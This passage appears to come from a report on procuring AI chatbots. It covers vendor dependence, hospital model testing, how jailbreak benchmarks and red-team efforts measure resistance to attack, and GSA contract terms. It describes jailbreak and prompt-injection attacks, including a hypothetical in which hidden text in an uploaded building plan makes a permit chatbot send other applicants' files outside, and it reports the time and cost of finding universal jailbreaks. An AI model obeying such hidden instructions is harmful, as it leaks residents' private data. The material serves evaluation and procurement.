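Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own practices. People often exaggerate how careful they are, especially to a regulator. But firms had little reason to overstate their dependence on vendors, which makes the 81 percent figure more believable.

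It isn't clear whether this dependence is growing. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of all AI uses came from third parties, but the 53 percent in 2026 covers only the most important systems, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Large firms may have less bargaining power than their size suggests, because three suppliers account for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey, according to 凤凰网.

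Neither the American interviews nor these British figures show how companies rank security against price or capability. A bank that relies on assurances might reject a vendor whose assurances looked weak, or it might choose a product for its price and features and collect the assurances afterwards for its records.

### Local testing in hospitals

Hospitals have good reason to test AI themselves, because a model that worked well on one group of patients may not work on another. Hardy and colleagues cite an earlier study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by its measured accuracy. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes local evaluation as checking how a model performs in a particular hospital instead of on a generic dataset.

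Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 national survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that about 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate how a patient's condition would develop. Of the hospitals with such models, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

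These percentages depend on what counts as evaluating. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that in the 2024 round of the survey, hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated with their own data. The researchers counted only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of it. If Nong and colleagues used a similar cut-off, some of the hospitals outside the 61 percent tested a few of their models. But hospitals reported their own practice, and nobody checked how thorough the tests were.

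Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from their records-software vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins or in larger health systems also tested more. Buying a model may lead a hospital to trust the vendor's tests, but the difference may have more to do with money, since wealthier hospitals can better afford to build and test models. The hospitals with the least expertise seem to depend most on vendors' claims. Nong says rural and poorly funded hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that vendors may have designed for very different patients.

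Local tests on ordinary patient records also reveal little about how well a model withstands deliberate attacks. This matters more now that hospitals are buying generative AI, which is more exposed to prompt injection than a model that calculates a risk score from test results. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Among those users, 85 percent had tools from third-party developers and 29 percent had developed some themselves, compared with 55 percent of predictive AI users who had developed some themselves. If hospitals still test the models they build more often than those they buy, they probably test generative AI less than predictive AI.

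About a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, and a similar share used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. An attacker could write to the chatbot directly, or try to get hidden instructions into a chart through a document from outside the hospital.

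## What benchmark scores say about resistance to attack

A hospital or city that can't run its own attacks on a chatbot may look for a published safety score. Many of these scores measure only how a model answers undisguised harmful requests. A buyer learns more from tests that include attacks, but the results depend on which attacks the testers used, how many times they tried and how they set up the model.

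### How a safety test produces a number

Testers send a model a fixed set of prompts, and a grader decides whether each answer is acceptable. The score is the share of answers that pass. The grader is often another AI model, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive.

AILuminate, a family of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how many choices go into that share. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the version that measures resistance to jailbreaks. They began with about 12,000 public prompts and kept 264, with 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. To be kept, a prompt had to have been answered unsafely by at least two of 12 trial systems, and they favoured prompts that most of the systems had answered safely. The failure rates therefore apply to these prompts rather than to harmful requests in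 general.

A group of AI models graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harm as acceptable, and again on whether it gave practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale made the answer unsafe. The group passed 16.4 percent of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe and failed 37.9 percent of those labeled safe. It had been tuned to miss few dangerous answers, which tends to cause more false alarms.

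A buyer can't correct the published scores by applying the grader's measured error rate. If the grader had failed 37.9 percent of safe answers throughout the benchmark, even perfectly safe models would have had a failure rate of 37.9 percent. The actual rate under attack was 18.65 percent, so the grader must have wrongly failed a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the human-labelled set. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough for comparing systems.

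Most of the grades depend on how a system's failure rate compares with that of a reference system. "Good" means that the system failed between half and one and a half times as often as the reference. If the reference failed on 20 percent of prompts, a system that failed on 29 percent would still be "Good", and a seller could quote the grade without giving either rate.

A combined score can hide a bad result on one test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. Including attacks is better than leaving them out, but if the five tests counted equally, a model that scored 95 on each public test and 50 under attack would get 86 overall, the same as a model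 that scored 86 on all five. A buyer worried about attacks should look up the attack result separately.

### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A written exam on traffic rules has poor construct validity as a test of steering, no matter how carefully examiners mark it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of the papers presenting these benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they measure concepts researchers disagree on, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or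 statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others can't easily tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

These percentages are approximate, because when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out the private tests that vendors quote in their marketing, which may well be worse. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) continues this work by applying two standard checks of construct validity to 56 benchmarks: whether a test agrees with other tests of the same property, and whether it can be told apart from tests of different properties.

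Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure something different from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

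| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ANLI | It answers language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It still refuses harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks from two automated methods | It still refuses harmful requests | −42.8% and −28.4% |

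Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked the models' capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A vendor could switch its permit chatbot to a larger model, report a better truthfulness score and call the chatbot safer, even though it might resist attacks no better than before.

A test that tracks capability can still be useful, since residents benefit from a chatbot that avoids misconceptions. But these results give no reason to expect a more capable model to withstand jailbreaks better. The negative correlations are weak, and with only 26 models, some could be due to chance. A benchmark's label can also mislead. Researchers classify ANLI as a test of adversarial robustness, but its questions were designed to fool models that are now obsolete.

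The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, supports this finding with newer data. It compares how well models scored on a graduate-level science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A buyer can't infer that effort from a capability ranking.

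### The same requests with and without an attack

The clearest way to check whether a model with a good safety score resists attack is to test it on the same requests with and without the attack. Maple and colleagues sent their 264 prompts to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with 11 known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
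|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Under attack, the models worsened most on the kinds of harm where they had scored best on plain requests. A buyer who saw only the results for plain requests would think the models were about 13 times less likely to give unsafe answers about violent crime than about sexual content. Under attack, the two rates were almost the same. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work by getting around refusals and so have the most effect where models refuse most often.

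The 1.56 percent failure rate for violent crimes represents just three failures in 192 answers, from 24 prompts given to eight models. One more failure would have raised the rate to 2.08 percent, but the increase to 16.67 percent is far too large to be explained by a difference of a few answers.

The overall average also hides large differences between models. The three smaller models worsened by about 21 percentage points on average, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed as a group. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

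These three may be robust. They may also have misunderstood the disguised requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a familiar attack, and the grader may have misgraded some answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for a buyer.

The choice of attacks affects a benchmark score as much as the choice of model does. The most effective category of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time and the least effective 12.0 percent, so a tester could cut the reported rate by two-thirds by switching from the strongest category to the weakest.

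Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. In the earlier version, from October 2025, attacks raised the unsafe rate by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in the new one. MLCommons had changed the models, prompts, attacks and grader, so the drop doesn't show progress across the industry, though a vendor could present it that way.

The new version covers only single text messages to models without tools, and all eight models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. It doesn't test malicious instructions hidden in documents, so a city could not tell from even an excellent grade how its chatbot would handle a building plan containing them.

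### How much effort an attacker needs

Testers can also measure how long it takes to find an attack that works. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. Both systems would have failed a pass-or-fail test, and the result would not have shown the roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed.

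Those two figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies pointed out that a model can therefore look very robust in its system card until the public tries other kinds of requests. A city is more likely to care about residents' files than biological weapons, so the card's most impressive number may be of little use to it.

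Effort also depends on the attacker. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. Another expert might be luckier or have better ideas, so the difference between six and seven hours means little, but the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours means a lot.

The institute's more recent tests haven't found a system that resists every attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. They took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

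FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards in dollars. It tested the same automatically generated attacks on four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than $300 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

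The $14,000 figure is a minimum, and the true cost could be much higher, but it applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 guided by experts. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. Skilled attackers don't search at random, and for some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks with expert guidance.

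### One try and many tries

Sellers usually quote accuracy on a single try, which can hide unreliability even when nobody is attacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when scored on how often they would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

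Small differences between models on one try became large over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on 16 (63.0 percent against 92.4 percent). These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a permit chatbot, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong.

Safeguards caused a small part of Opus 5.5's shortfall. They blocked 1.6 percent of its answers, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. Buyers should count needless refusals as a fault, but buyers that score only accuracy reward vendors for loosening their safeguards.

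Repetition helps attackers for the same reason that it hurts ordinary users. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent over 100 attempts and 99 percent over 500. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports single-attempt success rates for 54 models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 76 percent for Astra and 99.7 percent for Neon. Astra's lead would therefore matter much less against a persistent attacker than against a casual one.

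Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. In each invented example below, the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success.

| Where the 1 percent comes from | Chance of success within 100 attempts | Within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance | 63% | 99% |
| One configuration in ten is vulnerable, and each attempt on it has a 10 percent chance | 10% | 10% |
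| One configuration in 100 always fails, and the others never do | 1% | 1% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure | More than 99% | More than 99% |

When weaknesses are concentrated in a few configurations, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success less than the formula predicts, as probably happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Ordinary mistakes cluster in a similar way. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

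Attackers can also reuse methods that work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key". The first success may take hundreds of attempts, but the next may take only one, and the attacker can share the method with others. Defenders can respond by suspending accounts or fixing the weakness. A vendor that blocks an attacker after 20 failed attempts may be safer than one with a slightly lower attack success rate and no monitoring. Neither a single-attempt rate nor the formula reflects this.

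### The system tested and the system bought

A score applies only to the model and settings that the testers used. Buyers can easily overlook the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 16 answers in a row right 67.6 percent of the time at high effort but only 35.3 percent at low effort. For Gemini 4 Neon, effort made almost no difference. Because more reasoning usually costs more, an integrator could quote the high-effort score but sell the low-effort version, and the buyer couldn't use other models' results to estimate how much worse that version would do.

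These tests measured accuracy, and effort may affect resistance to attack differently. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing power for each answer. But it tested Pro separately where it judged that this setting could materially change the risks. This is reasonable, but a buyer of Pro should check which results are for Pro itself.

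Model versions also change, sometimes without the buyer or integrator doing anything. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Even the testers may not know how well the final safeguards work. The Decoder reports that after the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration.

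An integrator can make a model either more or less resistant to attack. Maple and colleagues expect models with added filters to resist attacks better than the same models without them. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that people who run open-weight models can disable such filters and cheaply undo a model's refusal training. The developer can't repair copies that others already run. If the city's integrator hosts an open-weight model itself, a good score for the developer's own service may be little evidence of how well the chatbot resists attack.

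### The case for using scores anyway

Despite these faults, a benchmark is often better than anything else a small buyer has. Gray Swan runs the same tests on dozens of models and publishes the results, which no city could afford to do for one purchase. The alternative is usually a vendor's assurance of "high accuracy", and a buyer can't compare two such assurances. MLCommons also published its grader's error rates, so outsiders can judge how far to trust its results.

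Imprecise tests can still reveal large differences. In FAR.AI's test, the cheapest and most expensive models to attack differed by a factor of more than 200, so their order would stay the same even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of five. But a buyer shouldn't use such a test to choose between two models that differ by a few percent.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private and MLCommons withholds its attacks so that developers can't train their models on them. Buyers therefore have to trust the tester, though MLCommons reduces this problem by letting authorised auditors and researchers examine the full evidence.

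Benchmarks are probably most useful for ruling systems out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard based on attacks that some developers already defend against, and suggests that governments could require it in procurement. A system that fails has a known weakness that some competitors have fixed, although one that passes might still be easy to break in other ways. FAR.AI would have to keep adding attacks, or vendors could defend only against those on the list.

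### What to ask for alongside a score

Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for procurement must explain why it includes or excludes each attack and kind of harm, and what it leaves uncovered. A buyer also needs to know:

- the exact configuration, including the reasoning setting, the date of the test, and anything the vendor has changed since
- the results for plain requests and for attacks, reported separately for each kind of harm
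- who or what carried out the attacks, how skilled they were, and whether they could adapt to this system's defences
- how many attempts they made on each target, with the success rate after one attempt and after many
- what counted as a success and how serious the successes were. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use
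- how often the grader disagreed with people
- the number of test items and the margin of error
- how often the system refused harmless requests under the same settings
- who chose, ran and paid for the test, and which other tests the vendor ran but did not report.

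## What contracts promise about safety

A vendor can answer every question about a benchmark score honestly and still owe the buyer nothing when the system fails, because what it owes depends on the contract. Few safety claims seem to be written into contracts. Only 3 percent of the provisions in the state contracts Kim and Kesari studied dealt with cybersecurity.

GSA spent much of 2026 writing stronger terms for federal purchases. Its AI clause, in force since October, lets agencies run their own tests on a system and suspend it at any time. But GSA doesn't appear to have set a standard for how well systems must resist attack, and an agency whose chatbot leaked data could struggle to recover its losses.

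### Terms that matter after an attack

A warranty is a promise that a product has a certain quality. If a vendor warrants that its permit chatbot will perform as its documentation describes, the city can claim compensation when it doesn't, but only for qualities that the documentation covers. Software companies commonly disclaim every warranty that isn't written into the contract by selling their products "as is". They often add an entire-agreement clause, so that earlier statements in demonstrations, advertisements and perhaps questionnaires don't count. A city that relied on a vendor's AI FactSheet should therefore attach it to the contract.

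Two other terms affect who pays for a loss. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes, often to the fees for the previous 12 months, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the buyer. It covers only the types of claim it names, so an indemnity against copyright claims does not help a city whose residents sue over leaked files.

The remaining terms give the buyer information or let it end the contract early. An audit right lets the buyer inspect or test the system. Notice terms require the vendor to report breaches, and to report model changes so that the buyer knows when earlier test results may no longer apply. Sometimes the buyer can terminate only after the vendor has had time to fix the problem. These terms don't compensate anyone, but they can shorten the time a fragile system stays in use.

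### A leak under ordinary software terms

In a hypothetical example, a vendor advertises that its permit chatbot refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and a city pays $200,000 a year for it. Someone uploads a building plan containing hidden text, and the chatbot sends other applicants' files to an outside address. The leak costs the city $1 million: $600,000 to notify and help the applicants, $250,000 for an investigation and $150,000 to replace the chatbot.

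In a common type of contract, the vendor promises "reasonable security", disclaims all other warranties, excludes indirect losses and caps its liability at one year's fees.

The advertisement may be true, which is the city's first problem. The vendor measured refusals of openly harmful requests, and the attacker never made one. Even if the attacker had, a 99 percent refusal rate allows for 100 failures in 10,000 requests, so one leak wouldn't disprove it. The entire-agreement clause probably keeps the advertisement out of the contract anyway. The city might still sue over a false statement that led it to buy, but it would have to show that the vendor made such a statement.

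The promise of reasonable security is more useful. The city could argue that prompt injection was a well-known danger and that a careful vendor would have required a person to approve every message containing an applicant's file. The vendor could reply that it had filters, a clean SOC 2 report and a model as robust as its competitors'. Since the contract doesn't name a test or an acceptable attack success rate, a court would have to decide what was reasonable.

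If the city won, it would recover at most $200,000, a fifth of its losses. If the court treated everything except the replacement as an indirect loss, the city would get $150,000. Buyers with more bargaining power sometimes negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches. A cap of five times the annual fee would cover the whole $1 million, but the city would still have to prove that the vendor had broken its promise.

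### How GSA's clause changed during 2026

GSA issued the first public draft of its clause 552.239-7001 in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry quickly objected to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June, received more than 75 comments over the summer, and released the final wording in late September.

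| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the LLM is incidental | LLMs, chatbots, agents and productivity tools in which the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | Vendor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" |
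| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must explain an adverse decision | Right to run automated assessments |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same, with immediate notice of emergency changes | Within seven days, for material changes |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
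| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped, with the percentage left blank | Capped at 25 percent of the order |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails, including over click-through terms |

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets buyers depart from its usual regulation before formal rulemaking is complete. It planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking was still to come in late November, so the wording could change again.

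GSA's clause covers more products than vendors wanted. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association with more than 40 members, including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to widen the exemption for commercial products to cover software applications and cloud services generally. GSA instead included document and productivity tools that have an LLM as a material feature in the clause. An office package with an assistant that reads incoming email may be exempt from testing under M-25-22, but it would probably come under GSA's clause if an agency used the assistant.

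Vendors did better on how the government may use their systems. In March, GSA wanted a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and didn't want a system to refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract or order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also centres on how far a vendor may restrict government use.

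Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft still banned refusals. Pullin and colleagues wrote that the ban was gone, while Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed it among the provisions that had hardly changed. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* doesn't include the ban among the government's licence rights, which fits Pullin and colleagues' reading, although GSA could have moved it to another part of the clause. The uncertainty matters for security because a vendor might not know whether it could still block a suspicious request under its own misuse policy.

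GSA cut the terms on political neutrality most, removing most references to the "Unbiased AI Principles", although vendors must still supply related documents on request. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, as saying the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The government can still test LLMs for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said could mean different things to different people.

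### Security duties without a test or a threshold

The main security duty in the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was to protect government data with "reasonable technical, administrative, physical, and organizational safeguards". GSA also wanted "adequate defense in depth" and continuous monitoring to prevent intrusions and disclosures caused by "human or machine error". If a chatbot follows instructions hidden in a building plan, that is arguably a machine error, so this wording could cover prompt injection. But GSA didn't specify a test, a maximum attack success rate or a payment for breaching either duty, and no such terms appear in the law firms' summaries of the later versions.

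The right to test could do more for robustness. In March, GSA reserved the right to assess a system "as deployed and configured for government users" and required the vendor to provide tools for running the tests automatically. An agency could have used an automated attacker like the one in Anthropic's tests and kept the attacks secret.

Will reports that the final clause still allows automated assessments for safety and "other factors determined by the Government". But agencies would have to decide to include attacks in these assessments, and the agencies GAO audited had too few people who could design such tests.

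Vendors and GSA disagreed about what the clause should treat as the product. The June draft covered the model together with its standing instructions, knowledge bases, retrieval tools and guardrails. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to remove everything except the model, because developers control most of what the clause asks for. That reasoning is fair for duties about training, but an integrator decides which files its chatbot can open and whether it can send email, and those decisions can turn a model's mistake into a leak.

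GSA also asks vendors to warn agencies when a change weakens a system's safeguards, but the seven-day notice period in the March draft started only when the vendor identified the problem. A vendor that never repeats its attack tests after an update may have nothing to report, so careful testing creates more paperwork. GSA didn't say how large a change must be to require a warning. An agency might consider a rise in the attack success rate from 2 to 4 percent material because it doubles the risk, while the vendor might think it too small to mention.

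An agency would depend less on the vendor's judgment if it had access to a new model before the switch. In March, GSA wanted vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version and 15 days with a minor one before withdrawing the old model. An agency could then repeat its own attacks on the new version and compare the results.

Agencies also need to know which model they are using so they can read the right system card. The March draft gave vendors 30 days after the award to disclose the AI systems they used. According to Venable, the June draft gave them 120 days from the start of work unless the contract set another date, so an agency could have used a chatbot for almost four months before learning which model it ran on.

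### The same leak under GSA's clause

If a federal agency bought the permit chatbot under GSA's clause, it would probably learn about the leak sooner. Both drafts gave the vendor 72 hours after discovering a suspected incident to report it to the buying agency and the government's cyber-defence agency. The vendor then had to send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. Under the final clause, the vendor must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the buying agency can switch the chatbot off immediately.

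GSA also wants to keep vendors' staff from reading government data, which could make it harder to find out how the leak happened. Letson and colleagues report that the June draft required audit logs that track what a system does without capturing the data itself. Because the building plan counts as government data, the vendor's logs might show that the chatbot opened a file and sent a message, but not the hidden text that made it do so. To find that text, the agency would need to have kept the plan.

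The Business Software Alliance warned that treating routine system records as government data could make it harder for vendors to detect attacks. GSA's final wording lets security and maintenance providers see government data when they need it to perform the contract.

The agency might not recover more money than the city. The only cost that GSA's March clause expressly made vendors pay was decommissioning, and only if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had violated the Unbiased AI Principles. Sending applicants' files to a stranger would not violate those principles, which concern truthfulness and partisanship. The June version also made vendors liable only if they failed to fix the problem after written notice, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Even if the agency could now claim decommissioning costs after a leak,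 the new cap would limit them to $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

For the rest, the agency would have to claim that the vendor broke its duty to use reasonable safeguards, and would face much the same argument as the city about what was reasonable. GSA's clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, but if it doesn't cover damages for a leak, the vendor could argue that its $200,000 liability cap doesn't conflict with it. The agency might have other remedies under general procurement law. M-26-04 makes some requirements material to payment, which could help if the vendor had broken one of them, but a true statement about refusals wouldn't be a breach.

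The March draft therefore gave vendors a stated financial reason to avoid ideological answers but not to guard against attacks. A vendor that leaks government data can still lose the contract and its reputation, so vendors would not neglect security in favor of neutrality as much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. But GSA could have attached a financial cost to security failures as well as to ideological answers.

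### Why vendors refuse guarantees

The Business Software Alliance gives the fullest account of why vendors resist guarantees. Its comments on the June draft cover the clause's scope, data ownership, truthfulness and neutrality. Some of its reasoning would also apply to a promise that a system resists attack.

Its most basic argument is that LLMs are probabilistic, so no vendor can guarantee that every answer will be accurate. This is true, and the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, which suggests that nobody could promise perfect robustness either. But a contract can specify a failure rate. Cloud companies can't guarantee that their servers will never fail, yet they commonly promise 99.9 percent availability and give customers credits when they miss it. A rate is harder to promise for robustness because it depends on the attacker as well as the system.

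The alliance also objects to undisclosed government benchmarks, because vendors can't build a product to a specification they haven't seen. It would prefer public, widely accepted tests run with advance notice, but vendors could train their systems on those. A reasonable compromise would be for the agency to publish its method and pass mark but keep the attacks secret.

Many vendors can't control the developer whose model they use. They usually sign one general agreement with the developer, not one for each customer, and the alliance says vendors have little power to add government terms. Three senators made a similar complaint in June about contractors' liability for companies that have no direct contract with the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said the duties that the draft passed on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable.

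GSA partly addressed these objections. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and need to pass most of the clause's duties only to those that handle government data. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That approach makes sense for privacy, since a developer that never receives an agency's files can't leak them from its own servers. It works less well for prompt injection, because the developer's training affects whether the model follows hidden instructions even when an integrator runs the model on its own computers.

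The alliance's due diligence proposal would weaken a buyer's position further. The alliance wanted GSA to accept documents such as SOC 2 Type II reports and material from vendors' websites as proof that a supplier complies, and to let a contractor rely on them unless it actually knew of a violation. A small integrator does need some way to show that it chose its supplier carefully, but under this proposal a contractor would be safer collecting certificates than running its own tests, which might reveal a problem it would then have to act on.

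Change notices create a conflict between stability and security. The June draft let vendors give immediate notice of emergency changes, so the alliance overstates the problem when it argues that a 30-day wait could leave government systems exposed to a known weakness while a fix was ready. Its objection to writing individually to every contracting officer is stronger, because AI services change constantly. Publishing release notes would take vendors less work, but each agency would then have to notice which of the many updates affected its safeguards.

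Finally, vendors point out that customers share control. An agency may choose the model, write instructions for it and connect it to sensitive files. Shared control also limits Grossman's theory of warranties. The alliance concludes that the government should be responsible for LLMs it operates itself. A more balanced contract could list the tools and permissions the vendor has approved and make the vendor responsible only for failures that occur within those limits.

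The trade association's position fits the pessimistic prediction that vendors of all kinds will refuse to cover losses. But it is weak evidence, because an association has to represent its most cautious members, and some members may privately offer better terms to a large customer.

### Terms that other buyers could use

Private buyers can borrow from GSA's clause even though they have less bargaining power. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying the clause's combination of notice of model changes, access to the new model, and tests run by the buyer. A bank could ask for this at its next renewal, and a city could attach similar wording to its template. The European Union, Australia and the GovAI Coalition also offer standard terms for buying AI, but buyers can't infer what those terms require from GSA's choices.

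To make robustness enforceable, a buyer would have to add the details that GSA left out. The city in the leak example could ask an independent tester to attack the chatbot in 20 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts at each, using the tools and permissions listed in the contract. The chatbot would pass if the tester succeeded in no more than one scenario. The tester would repeat the tests after each change of model. If the chatbot failed, the vendor would have 30 days to fix the problem before the city could cancel the contract for a refund.

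The vendor could also promise to pay up to $1 million for any leak caused by an attack on that configuration, whether or not its safeguards had been reasonable. Grossman had this kind of warranty in mind. If a robust chatbot had a 2 percent chance of such a leak each year, the promise would cost its vendor an average of $20,000 a year. If a fragile one had a 20 percent chance, the promise would cost $200,000, the whole annual fee.

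A small integrator with a good product might still be unable to pay $1 million even once, and would then need insurance. Its insurer would also have a reason to test the chatbot.

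## Purchases where safety evidence and the decision can be compared

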